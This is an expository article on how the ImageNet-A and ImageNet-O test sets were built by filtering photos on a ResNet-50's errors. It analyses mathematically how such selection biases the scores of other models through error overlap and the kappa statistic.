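# Adversarial filtering in ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O: what test sets built from one model's errors measure

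## ImageNet classifiers and the idea of testing them on images a model gets wrong

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O are two sets of real, unedited photographs for testing image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, ran a widely used classifier, a ResNet-50, over a much larger collection and kept photographs on which it failed. Failure meant naming the wrong object for ImageNet-A and, for ImageNet-O, giving a confident answer when none of the answers available to the classifier was right. ImageNet-O belongs to the later version of the paper, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. Adversarial filtering means building a test set by discarding the candidates that a chosen model, called the filter model, handles correctly.

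### ImageNet and how classifiers score on it

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photos organised by WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns into a hierarchy of concepts. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it contains 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. ImageNet's builders searched several image search engines for the synonyms of each class, in English and in translation, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site to vote on whether each photo showed the class. A manual check of 1,500 test photos found only five labelling errors.

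Most research uses a smaller part, ImageNet-1K, which served an annual contest that began in 2010. It has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 photos for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. Researchers mostly report results on the validation photos, and often call these the "test set". Some classes are very narrow (120 are dog breeds), but no class contains another. In the full collection some classes do contain others, so a photo of a chair may be labeled "chair" or "furniture", as Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021) point out in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*. Many models train on the full collection, which some papers call ImageNet-21K and others ImageNet-22K, before they train on ImageNet-1K. Hendrycks and colleagues also took the photos for ImageNet-O from classes that ImageNet-1K leaves out.

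Top-1 accuracy is the share of photos for which a classifier's first answer matches the label. The contest used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which counts a mistake only when the right label is missing from the classifier's five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained person. The organisers then retired the classification track.

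A classifier also attaches a number to each answer. Its last layer produces a score $z_k$ for every class $k$, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value, the maximum softmax probability, is a simple measure of confidence. The probabilities must add up to one over the classes the model was trained on, so a photo of something outside those classes still gets a prediction, sometimes with high confidence. ImageNet-O tests out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising that such a photo belongs to none of those classes.

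### ResNets and vision transformers

A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and stacks many layers of them. Before ResNets, extra layers could make such a network worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a plain network with 34 layers made more errors than one with 18, even on the photos it had trained on. They fixed this by adding each block's input back to its output, so that a block computes $F(x) + x$ instead of $F(x)$. If a block's computation isn't useful, training can push $F$ towards zero and the input passes through unchanged. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, reached a top-1 error of 22.85% on ImageNet-1K, or about 77% accuracy, when He and colleagues combined its predictions over ten crops of each photo. The versions with 101 and 152 layers did slightly better. Models that share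 a basic design like this form an architecture family.

The vision transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), classifies images without convolution. It cuts each image into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a marker of its position. It then feeds the sequence to a transformer, a design from language processing, which handles the patches as it would words. From the first layer onwards, the model can combine information from any of the patches. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs, but a vision transformer must learn most of this from data.

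A vision transformer therefore needs a lot of data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet-1K alone, without strong safeguards against overfitting, the models scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. They did better with pretraining, which means training a model on a large dataset before adjusting it ("fine-tuning") on a smaller one. Their largest model, pretrained on 303 million photos held by Google, reached 88.55% on ImageNet-1K. Comparing a ResNet with a vision transformer thus often means comparing two training sets as well, which makes it harder to tell whether a test set is unfair to one architecture family.

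### Changing the pixels, changing the photos, choosing the photos

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training set. When the test set comes from a different source, which researchers call distribution shift, accuracy usually falls. Researchers can produce a shift in several ways, which support different conclusions.

The tester can alter an image's pixels. In the best-known case, an attacker computes a faint pattern that changes the classifier's answer but would not change a person's. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a dissertation by one of the creators of ImageNet-A, defines such an adversarial example as an image $x' = x + \epsilon$ for which the model's top class differs from its top class for $x$, where $\epsilon$ must stay small by some measure of distance. A common limit on the change to any pixel is 8/255 of the full brightness range. Other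 tests apply cruder damage without aiming at a particular model. ImageNet-C, for instance, applies 15 kinds of corruption to standard test photos. In both cases the tester can compare results with those for the original photo, so a new error must come from the alteration.

A second option is to collect new photos without using a model to select them, so that the distribution shift is unfiltered. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They took Flickr photos from about the same years, gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions, and produced a new test set of 10,000 photos, known as ImageNetV2. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a model's accuracy on the original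 set closely predicted its accuracy on the new one. Later work calls accuracy above such a prediction effective robustness. ObjectNet, another unfiltered set, is designed to vary the background, rotation and viewpoint of objects so that testers can separate their effects.

Recht and colleagues also split the change in error between two test sets into parts. Write $L_S$ for a model's error on the old test set $S$, $L_{S'}$ for its error on the new one, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ for the errors it would make on unlimited photos from the two sources. Then

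$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The first bracket measures how far researchers have tuned the model to the old test photos. The second measures the effect of the new source of photos. The third is sampling error, which for 10,000 photos is at most about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence. Because the models kept their ranking and the better ones did not lose more accuracy than the others, Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to the new source.

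Adversarial filtering affects the third bracket, which is due to chance only if nobody used the model's answers to choose the photos. ImageNet-A's photos were chosen using a ResNet-50's answers. For this filter model, the selection itself creates a gap between its error on the survivors (the photos left after filtering) and its error on the candidate pool (all the photos gathered beforehand). For a different model, the size of the gap depends on how far its mistakes coincide with those of the ResNet-50.

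Hendrycks and colleagues called the photos that remained after filtering natural adversarial examples. Like pixel-level adversarial examples, they were picked to make a model fail, but the two kinds have little else in common. No one computes a perturbation, and there is no correctly classified original to compare the photo with, so the cause of the error has to be in the scene or in how the camera captured it. The argument for studying these photos comes partly from computer security. Gilmer and colleagues had objected that research on tiny pixel changes assumes an unrealistic attacker, because real attackers can often submit any image they like. Such an attacker could look for photos that the classifier already gets wrong. Basart compares the filtered photos to those of an "adversarial photographer", a hypothetical attacker who may choose the scene and the camera angle but does not change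 the pixels afterwards.

### The case for filtering

Hendrycks and colleagues were also motivated by the standard test photos, which they thought were too easy because many are simple close-ups with the object in plain view. Consistent with this, Russakovsky and colleagues found that the labelled object fills 35.8% of the image in an average ImageNet-1K class, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with only 20 classes. However, the instructions to ImageNet's Mechanical Turk workers did encourage them to accept cluttered and partly hidden objects. Recht and colleagues could bring accuracy on their new photos back almost to the original level, but only by keeping the easiest photos in their candidate pool, the ones that workers had found most obvious. Their result also shows that the choice of which photos to keep can change scores by more than ten points, even when no classifier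 is used to make it.

The more serious worry is that classifiers may get easy photos right for the wrong reason. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" for a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. As a small demonstration, they trained a network to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same pattern, but no better than guessing once the shapes moved to different corners, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. An ordinary test set cannot expose a rule like this because it comes from the same source as the training set.

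The standard example with photographs is a cow on green pasture. Cows and grass occur together so often that a model can score well on cows by detecting grass. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial recognition service on three photos of cows. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for the photo on an alpine pasture. For the two seaside photos, its top five labels did not include "cow", though one list included "mammal".

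Three photos are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues also ran an experiment with automatic wildlife cameras. A classifier trained on pictures from some cameras misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those cameras and 41.04% of pictures from cameras at other sites. When they cropped every picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Removing most of the background more than halved the error rate at the new sites, but it was still more than twice the rate at the old ones. Cropping also makes the animal larger in the frame, so the missing background may not account for all of the improvement, and lighting differs between sites too. Background is clearly one shortcut among several. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) still lists links between object and background as a common shortcut for models trained on ImageNet.

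A classifier might label a photo "cow" whenever it detects pasture. It will then be right about nearly every cow on a pasture, and the filter will delete those photos. Photos of cows on beaches and in car parks will remain, and a model needs a better way of recognising cows to do well on them. Across many classes, filtering should leave photos that the filter model can't classify correctly by using its shortcuts.

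The weak point is that the filter checks only whether the ResNet-50's answer was right, not why. It removes a photo of a cow that the network recognised by its head and legs, as well as one that it recognised by the grass. It also keeps an ordinary photo of a cow that this particular network happened to misclassify. We can't determine from the shortcut argument how many of the remaining images are ordinary ones like this.

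The technique was already common in language research, where shortcuts are just as widespread. Geirhos and colleagues recount that BERT, a language model, beat chance at picking the right line of argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not". Builders of language datasets responded by running models on their candidate questions and removing the ones that such cues could solve. Basart says that nobody had collected an image dataset this way before ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, though he credits the basic idea to a 1995 work by Kah Kay Sung on selecting examples for object detection. He also notes that the language filters removed only the easiest examples, while the image filter kept only the hardest.

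### Two questions about the scores

Geirhos and colleagues list ImageNet-A among their promising benchmarks. One of their conditions for a good test is that most current models struggle with it, and ImageNet-A easily met that condition. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that was not used to select the photos, classified about 2% of them correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues took results like this as evidence of transfer, meaning that examples chosen to fool one model tend to fool others too, and therefore as evidence that classifiers share weaknesses.

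The same number has another possible explanation. Like ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet-1K, so it may repeat many of ResNet-50's accidental mistakes as well as its systematic ones. Filtering against one model may therefore exaggerate how hard the photos are for similar models, especially ResNets, compared with models of a different design.

The other question is what a low score on ImageNet-A shows about brittleness that a test on new, unfiltered photos would not. This question would remain even if the filter treated every architecture family alike. People read a low score as a sign that classifiers are brittle, meaning that they fail when conditions differ slightly from those of their training. The photos in ImageNet-A were chosen because the filter model got them wrong, though it got many others in the same pool right.

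## How the ImageNet-A photos were chosen

A ResNet-50 had to misclassify a photo for it to enter ImageNet-A, but that was only one of the conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose the classes, the websites to search, how many mistakes of each kind to allow and, at the end, the individual photos. These choices all affect what a low score on the final 7,500 photos means.

### The classes and the candidate pool

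Hendrycks and colleagues kept 200 of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes, chosen so that any mistake among them would be egregious. Mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier shows less of a fault in a classifier than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. They left out rare classes such as "snow leopard", objects that have changed a lot since 2012, such as "iPod", vague classes such as "spiral", and common backdrops such as "valley". They also reduced groups of overlapping classes, for example keeping "bee" but dropping "honeycomb", "bee house" and "bee eater".

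The list has five dog breeds, compared with 120 in ImageNet-1K. But it still has some closely related classes, such as monarchs, cabbage butterflies and lycaenids (a family of small butterflies), which are three separate classes, so not every error on ImageNet-A is as absurd as the example of the cat and the candle.

Limiting the test to 200 classes makes it easier by itself. Ordinary classifiers get more than 90% of the standard ImageNet photos of these classes right, and that figure is the right baseline for an ImageNet-A score, rather than the roughly 77% that a ResNet-50 reaches on all 1,000 classes. The shorter list of answers also changes which photos count as mistakes. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) ran a close relative of ResNet-50 on some of the photos. It labelled a garter snake "stone wall" and a lynx "park bench",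 and neither label is among the 200 classes. A network restricted to those classes can't give either answer, and its next choice may be correct.

Hendrycks and colleagues collected candidate photos from iNaturalist, where users have uploaded and labelled millions of wildlife photos; Flickr, where users tag their pictures; and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They needed a very large pool because some classes would have had no photos left after the first round of filtering if they had used only ImageNet's own test photos.

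Photos from these sources probably differ from ImageNet photos even before filtering. People usually upload photos to iNaturalist to record a sighting, so the animal may be distant and half hidden in the grass. Li and colleagues found that many objects in ImageNet-A were smaller in the frame than those in ImageNet, and that the backgrounds were more cluttered. Either the pool of source photos or the filter could have caused these differences. To separate their effects, researchers would have to compare the photos the filter kept with those it rejected from the same pool.

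The users' labels and tags also served as the correct answers during filtering. If a tag names something the photo doesn't show, a network that correctly names what is there gets marked wrong, and the photo stays in. Only the people who inspected the photos at the end could catch these errors.

### Two networks, ten crops and a 15% limit

The filter model was a pair of ResNet-50s, both pretrained on ImageNet-1K. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned one on the 200 classes and left the other unchanged, using only 200 of its 1,000 outputs. The two had similar accuracy on ordinary photos of the 200 classes. Basart explains that the team picked ResNet-50 because so many people use it. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), they used the version from the software library PyTorch, and this version differs subtly from others. Only these two trained networks are therefore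 certain to misclassify the photos, and another ResNet-50, trained afresh, may get some of them right.

Using only 200 of the network's 1,000 outputs raises the probability it gives the correct class, because softmax then divides by a sum of 200 terms instead of 1,000. If the full network gives "dragonfly" 10% and spreads 50% over classes outside the 200, "dragonfly" gets 20% when only the 200 are used.

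Hendrycks and colleagues ran both networks on ten crops of every photo. By convention these are the four corners and the centre, plus a mirror image of each. Instead of combining the ten predictions into one answer, as the inventors of the ResNet had done, the team threw a photo out if either network classified any single crop correctly. They also threw it out if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. With $y$ for the correct class of photo $x$, $\hat{y}_m(x_c)$ for the answer of network $m$ to crop $c$, and $p_m(y \mid x)$ for its confidence in the correct class, a photo survived only if

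$$\hat{y}_m(x_c) \neq y \ \text{ for } m = 1, 2 \text{ and } c = 1, \dots, 10, \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_m(y \mid x) \leq 0.15 \ \text{ for } m = 1, 2$$

This rule requires a photo to be misclassified twenty times, not just once. A photo that the networks get right on 30% of crops has a 70% chance of being misclassified on a single try. If the twenty tries were independent, its chance of being misclassified on all of them would be $0.7^{20}$, or less than one in a thousand. The actual chance is higher because the crops overlap and the two networks are closely related, but it is still well below 70%.

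Testing ten crops therefore removes photos that a network gets wrong only because of unlucky framing. This partly addresses the concern that the filter keeps ordinary photos that one network happened to miss, but the two networks may share a quirk that makes them fail on an ordinary photo at every crop. A mislabeled photo will usually pass the filter too, since the networks are unlikely to predict its incorrect label for any crop.

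The 15% limit on the correct class's probability removes near misses. If a network gives "lynx" 40% and the correct "Persian cat" 30%, the limit removes the photo even though the network misclassified it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the correct class to have low confidence, as it does after a pixel-level attack designed to produce any wrong answer. Their rule doesn't restrict the wrong answer's probability, so the top answer could have 90% or 16%. Li and colleagues describe this step as deleting photos that the network misclassified with low confidence, which would be a different rule. ImageNet-O, unlike ImageNet-A, did require confidence in a wrong answer.

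In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) applied various filters to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos. Keeping every photo that one ResNet-50 got wrong left about a quarter of them, which gives an idea of how lenient misclassification alone would have been as a criterion for ImageNet-A.

Guo also tried a much larger set of 324 crops per photo, at many levels of zoom. Among correctly labelled photos that the ResNet-50 had got wrong at the centre crop, at least one of the 324 crops gave the right answer for 90%. The usual ten crops each include most of the picture, so a small animal stays small in all of them. A filter that zoomed in would probably have rejected many of the photos now in ImageNet-A. With so many crops, however, some of the correct answers must be flukes. Among mislabelled photos, at least one crop produced the incorrect label for 78%.

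### The cap on repeated mistakes and the choice by hand

After this filter, a few kinds of mistake, such as confusion between Persian cats and lynxes, dominated the remaining photos. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted ImageNet-A to contain a wide variety of errors, so they drew up a shortlist in which each confusion appeared at most 15 times.

The cap removes photos that both networks misclassified, and it changes the mix of those that remain. A confusion that occurred 500 times is cut to 15 photos, while one that occurred three times keeps all three. One therefore can't use ImageNet-A to estimate which mistakes a ResNet-50 makes most often. The cap may also make shortcuts harder to expose, because a strong shortcut should produce the same mistake many times, and the cap cuts back repeated mistakes. Rare confusions then make up a larger share of the test set, and they are more likely to include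 accidents.

Graduate students made the final choice, going through the shortlists over several months and picking photos that were valid, showed only one of the classes and were of high quality. Basart explains that the team used "high quality" to mean a single, recognisable example of the class. Many of ImageNet's own test photos show objects from several classes, and the usual annotation methods don't reliably remove these. The students therefore memorised the classes so that they would notice when a photo fitted two.

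This makes the test fairer, since few would blame a classifier for missing an object that a person can't make out either. But the filter had already removed the photos that the networks could classify, and the students then removed the photos that people could not. Together, these steps were bound to produce a large gap in accuracy between people and a ResNet-50, even if the two would have done about equally well on the whole pool. The gap confirms that the network fails on some clear photos, but its size doesn't measure how common those photos are.

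The students' inspection probably removed many wrong labels too. When Guo applied the ImageNet-A rule to ImageNet's validation photos without inspecting the results, 24.1% of the selected photos had a wrong label, compared with about 10% in a check of the released ImageNet-A. The two pools of photos differ, so the inspection may not explain the whole gap.

### One class from start to finish

Hendrycks and colleagues give the numbers for one class, dragonflies, whose photos they downloaded from iNaturalist.

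| Stage | Photos left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded | 81,413 | – |
| After the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| After the cap on repeated confusions | 1,452 | 16.3% |
| Chosen by hand | 80 | 5.5% |

Only one in 1,018 photos was kept. The ResNet-50 filter reduced the number of photos by a factor of nine, the cap by a factor of six, and selection by hand by a factor of 18. The networks removed by far the most photos, but the students kept the smallest share of those they were given. If ImageNet-A included every photo the two networks got wrong, it would have more than 100 times as many dragonflies.

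For 89% of the dragonfly photos in the pool, at least one of the networks got some crop right or gave "dragonfly" a fair amount of confidence. The remaining 11% understates the ordinary error rate, because an ordinary test gives a network only one try at each photo. A classifier can get nearly all of ImageNet-A's 80 dragonflies wrong and still recognise most of the dragonflies on iNaturalist.

The cap allows at most 15 dragonfly photos per wrong class, so a shortlist of 1,452 must include dragonflies mistaken for at least 97 of the other 199 classes. Without the cap, a few wrong classes might have made up most of the list.

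The students had a lot of freedom at the last stage. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they could have chosen hundreds more dragonfly photos from the shortlist, so most of the photos left out may have been suitable. The students knew that a network had misclassified every photo they saw, and they may have favoured the most striking errors. A different set of 80 might have been somewhat easier or harder for other models. The dragonfly class is also more than twice the average size for ImageNet-A, which is 37.5 photos per class.

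### Keeping the hardest or removing the easiest

Language researchers use milder filters. In the best-known one, AFLite, simple classifiers train on random parts of a dataset and make predictions for the rest. The algorithm then deletes the examples these classifiers most consistently get right, and repeats the process. Examples they get right only some of the time can stay.

If a network always gets 50 of 100 photos right, sometimes gets 30 right and never gets 20 right, it will still score above zero after the easiest 50 are removed, but it will score zero if only the hardest 20 are kept. AFLite is a filter of the first kind, which removes the most predictable photos and leaves a set that still resembles the original task. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that filtering ImageNet with AFLite lowered the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a strong convolutional network, from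 84.4% to 63.5%. ImageNet-A is a sample of only the hardest photos, and the two ResNet-50s' score on it was fixed at zero in advance.

Basart notes that the examples AFLite keeps are not reliably hard for models weaker than the ones used for filtering, whereas ImageNet-A's photos are hard for both weaker and stronger models. He considers this an advantage of the image filter. The difference may only reflect how much stricter that filter is, since a weaker network of the same kind is unlikely to do much better on photos that two networks got wrong twenty times.

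The comparison with language datasets grew more prominent in later versions of the paper. The early text presents the photos as natural adversarial examples, a realistic counterpart to pixel-level attacks, meant to measure worst-case performance. In the abstract of the version published in 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a simple filtering technique for creating datasets "with limited spurious cues", which is also the aim of the language filters. Basart's dissertation, from the end of that year, mostly calls the photos "adversarially filtered examples".

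The procedure stayed the same when the description changed. An earlier text of the paper and Basart's dissertation give the same three sources, ten-crop and 15% rules, cap of 15 and dragonfly counts. Basart mainly adds detail, such as the reason for choosing ResNet-50 and the definition of a high-quality photo. The new description claims more than the old one, but no step of the procedure examined the cues in the photos.

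### Distance from ImageNet and human accuracy

Hendrycks and colleagues also measured how far the finished set lies from ImageNet, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, one runs two sets of images through Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and records the values in one of its last layers. Each set then has an average $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the values vary together. The distance is

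$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

and equals zero when the averages and covariances match. Between ImageNet's own validation and test sets it is about 1. Between ImageNet-A and ImageNet it is about 50.

So ImageNet-A clearly isn't just a harder sample from the same source as ImageNet, but the distance doesn't show which step caused the difference. Photos from iNaturalist would differ from ImageNet's even without a filter, and a different mix of classes also raises the distance. So does a small sample, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 photos where ImageNet's validation set has 50,000. Inception is also a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, so photos chosen because another such network misclassifies them may be unusual by Inception's measure even if they look ordinary to a person. The distance between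 ImageNet and the unfiltered pool would show how much of the 50 was there before the filter.

The photos are apparently not very hard for people. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%, close to what ordinary classifiers achieve on standard photos of the same classes. They based this estimate on the team's own graduate students, however. Graduate students had also labelled the dataset, after memorising the classes and discarding photos in which they could not recognise the object. Someone who had never seen the list of classes would probably do worse.

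Li and colleagues cropped ImageNet-A photos by hand to the labelled objects and ran a separate human test on them. Skilled annotators did far better than the classifiers. This is evidence that people can recognise the objects, but it can't confirm the 90% figure for the full photos because the cropping removed the backgrounds.

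## What selecting on one model's errors does to every model's score

A filtered test set gives its filter model a score of zero. Any other model's score depends on how good that model is and on how often it is right where the filter model is wrong. Call the filter model $f$ and the other model $g$. If a test set consists of every photo in the candidate pool that $f$ misclassified, the accuracy of $g$ on it is

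$$A_g = \frac{P(g \text{ right and } f \text{ wrong})}{P(f \text{ wrong})}$$

Both probabilities are shares of the whole pool. For ImageNet-A, "$f$ wrong" stands for the full filtering rule, and later selection steps changed the mix of photos again. This simple version is enough to show the main effect.

### Three equally good models

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 photos, three models each classify 900 correctly: the filter model $f$, a second model with a similar design and the same training data, and a third model unrelated to either.

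| Model | Right on the whole pool | Right together with $f$ | Right where $f$ is wrong | Score on the 100 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model $f$ | 900 | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| Sibling | 900 | 885 | 15 | 15% |
| Unrelated model | 900 | 860 | 40 | 40% |

The three models would score the same on an unfiltered test. On the images left after filtering, the unrelated model scores 25 points higher than the sibling, only because it shares fewer correct answers with $f$.

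If the unrelated model does the filtering instead, the test set is the 100 photos it misclassified. $f$ was right on 40 of those, so $f$ scores 40% and the unrelated model scores 0%. The ranking has reversed, although neither model has changed. The same happens with any two models of equal accuracy that don't make exactly the same mistakes, because each correctly classifies some photos that the other gets wrong, and the number of such photos is the same for both.

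If $f$ and $g$ made their mistakes independently, $g$ would be right on 90% of the photos that $f$ got wrong, the same as on those $f$ got right, so filtering would not lower its score. If they made identical mistakes, $g$ would score 0% on the filtered set. The unrelated model in the example falls in between because some photos are hard for almost any classifier.

Accuracy matters as well as overlap. A model that gets 950 of the 1,000 photos right must be right on at least 50 of the survivors, since $f$ was right on only 900. With $p_f$ and $p_g$ for the two models' accuracies on the pool, a better model's score can't fall below

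$$\frac{p_g - p_f}{1 - p_f}$$

So a model can score high on a filtered set because it is better, because its errors differ from those of the model used for filtering, or both. For ImageNet-A, ImageNet accuracy only partly separates these explanations, because the unfiltered pool came from other websites and a model's accuracy on it may be quite different.

### Errors that the filter hides

The survivors include no photo that $f$ got right, so they can't reveal a mistake that $g$ makes and $f$ does not. The full error rate of $g$ on the pool has two terms:

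$$P(g \text{ wrong}) = P(f \text{ wrong})\,P(g \text{ wrong} \mid f \text{ wrong}) + P(f \text{ right})\,P(g \text{ wrong} \mid f \text{ right})$$

The first term covers the surviving photos and the second covers the deleted ones. A filtered test set measures $P(g \text{ wrong} \mid f \text{ wrong})$, which is $1 - A_g$, and provides no information about the second term. In the example, the unrelated model and the sibling each make 100 errors, but the test set counts only the errors on surviving photos, which are 60 for the unrelated model and 85 for the sibling. It leaves out their 40 and 15 errors on deleted photos.

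A classifier's losses on the photos that a filter removes can outweigh its gains on the photos that remain. Of the dragonfly photos that Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded, the ResNet-50 filter kept 11% and removed 89%. A hypothetical classifier that scores 30% on the kept photos and misclassifies 1% of the removed ones has an error rate of about 8.6% on the whole pool. A newer classifier that scores 50% on the kept photos but misclassifies 4% of the removed ones has an error rate of about 9.1%. The newer one is slightly worse at recognising dragonflies, yet a test built from the kept photos would show an improvement of 20 points.

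This matters most for models that appeared long after the filter model. They may fail on kinds of photo that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and the filter removed those photos. Researchers usually report ordinary ImageNet accuracy alongside an ImageNet-A score, which should reveal some of these new mistakes, but only on photos like ImageNet's.

### How far classifiers' errors overlap

The example used invented numbers. Several studies have measured the real overlap, mostly on ImageNet's validation photos and for other purposes.

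Researchers had been tuning classifiers against the same ImageNet photos for years without overfitting to them as much as theory allowed. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) examined whether similarity between the models explained this. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet, ResNets and DenseNets, and computed the share of photos on which both models in a pair were right or both were wrong. Across all 2,145 pairs, this share averaged 0.85. It would have averaged 0.62 if the models had the same accuracies but their errors were independent.

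Writing $s$ for this similarity, one can get the top of the fraction in the central formula from three published numbers:

$$P(g \text{ right and } f \text{ wrong}) = \frac{(1 - s) + p_g - p_f}{2}$$

The 66 models had an average accuracy of 75.6%. If two models each have that accuracy and a similarity of 0.85, they differ in correctness on 15% of photos, and each is right where the other is wrong on 7.5%. Removing the photos that one model gets right leaves 24.4% of the original set. The other model is right on 7.5% of the original set, so it scores 31% on the photos that remain. If the two models' errors were independent, it would score 75.6%.

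Mania and colleagues also found that all 66 models classified the same 27.8% of the photos correctly and the same 4.7% incorrectly. That 4.7% is about a fifth of an average model's errors. A filter using any one of the 66 models would keep all of these misclassified photos, and the other 65 would score zero on them.

Raw similarity has the drawback that accurate models agree often by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of photos. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore used Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences, under the name "error consistency". With $c_{obs}$ for the observed agreement and $c_{exp}$ for the agreement expected by chance,

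$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_f p_g + (1 - p_f)(1 - p_g)$$

Independent errors give a $\kappa$ of 0 and identical errors give 1. When two models have the same accuracy $p$, the central formula reduces to

$$A_g = p\,(1 - \kappa)$$

so $\kappa$ is the fraction of its accuracy that a model loses when an equally good model does the filtering. The sibling in the example has a $\kappa$ of 0.83 with $f$, and the unrelated model has 0.56.

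Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, with one another and with people. They used ordinary photos, line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On all three kinds of altered picture, the networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. Agreement was somewhat higher on average between networks from the same architecture family, but the highest agreement, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which come from different families. Hendrycks and colleagues also use DenseNet-121 as their main example of transfer.

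That value comes from only 160 line drawings, however, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) is about how uncertain such estimates are. The paper also discusses how $\kappa$ depends on the two models' accuracies. Suppose a model with 80% accuracy misses every photo that a model with 90% accuracy misses, and some others too. The weaker model would score zero on a test set filtered with the better one, but $\kappa$ for the pair is only 0.62. The original formula is safer when the models' accuracies differ.

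The errors of networks and people overlapped much less. On the pictures with mixed shape and texture, ResNet-50 had an average $\kappa$ of 0.068 with people, compared with 0.331 between two people. Filtering on a network's errors should therefore lower human accuracy only slightly, which fits the estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. Newer models' errors overlap somewhat more with people's. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for models trained on web-scale data, reports $\kappa$ of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people, though on different images.

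### Photos that are hard for every model

Models' errors can overlap heavily because every classifier gets certain photos wrong, or because related models share mistakes that other designs avoid. Filtering puts models related to the filter model at a disadvantage only in the second case.

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, found strong evidence for the first. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and then retrained it repeatedly, usually changing one thing at a time, such as the random starting weights, the order of the photos or the learning rate. In one case they replaced the design with a DenseNet-121. Every retrained network had a $\kappa$ of around 0.7 with the original, and replacing the design made hardly any more difference than a new random start. The networks' average accuracy was 69%, so by the formula above a filter built on one would leave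 another with a score of about 21%.

Thirteen of these networks all classified the same 48.2% of validation photos correctly and the same 14.3% incorrectly. An average network got 31% wrong, so nearly half of its errors were on photos that all thirteen missed. Meding and colleagues repeated the count with eleven models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. They called 46.0% of the photos "trivial", meaning that at least ten of the eleven models got them right, and 11.5% "impossible", meaning that at least ten got them wrong. Wrong labels explained only a small part of the pattern. Nine people saw pairs of photos, one that all the networks got right and one that they all got wrong, and picked the harder one 81% of the time.

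When the team removed the trivial and impossible photos, $\kappa$ dropped sharply and came close to zero for many pairs of models. They concluded that the spread of difficulty in the dataset had hidden real differences between the models. Some of that drop was inevitable, because any two models agreed on almost all of the removed photos. The result still shows that models with different designs can err on quite different photos among those of medium difficulty.

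*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared ten model designs at labelling each pixel of hyperspectral images, which record many more bands of light than colour photos. Of the pixels that at least one model got wrong, 30% were misclassified by seven or more. In one round of training, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, nearly all from two classes, and all ten got 1,156 of these wrong in all five rounds. Most of the shared errors therefore persisted when the models were trained from new random starting weights.

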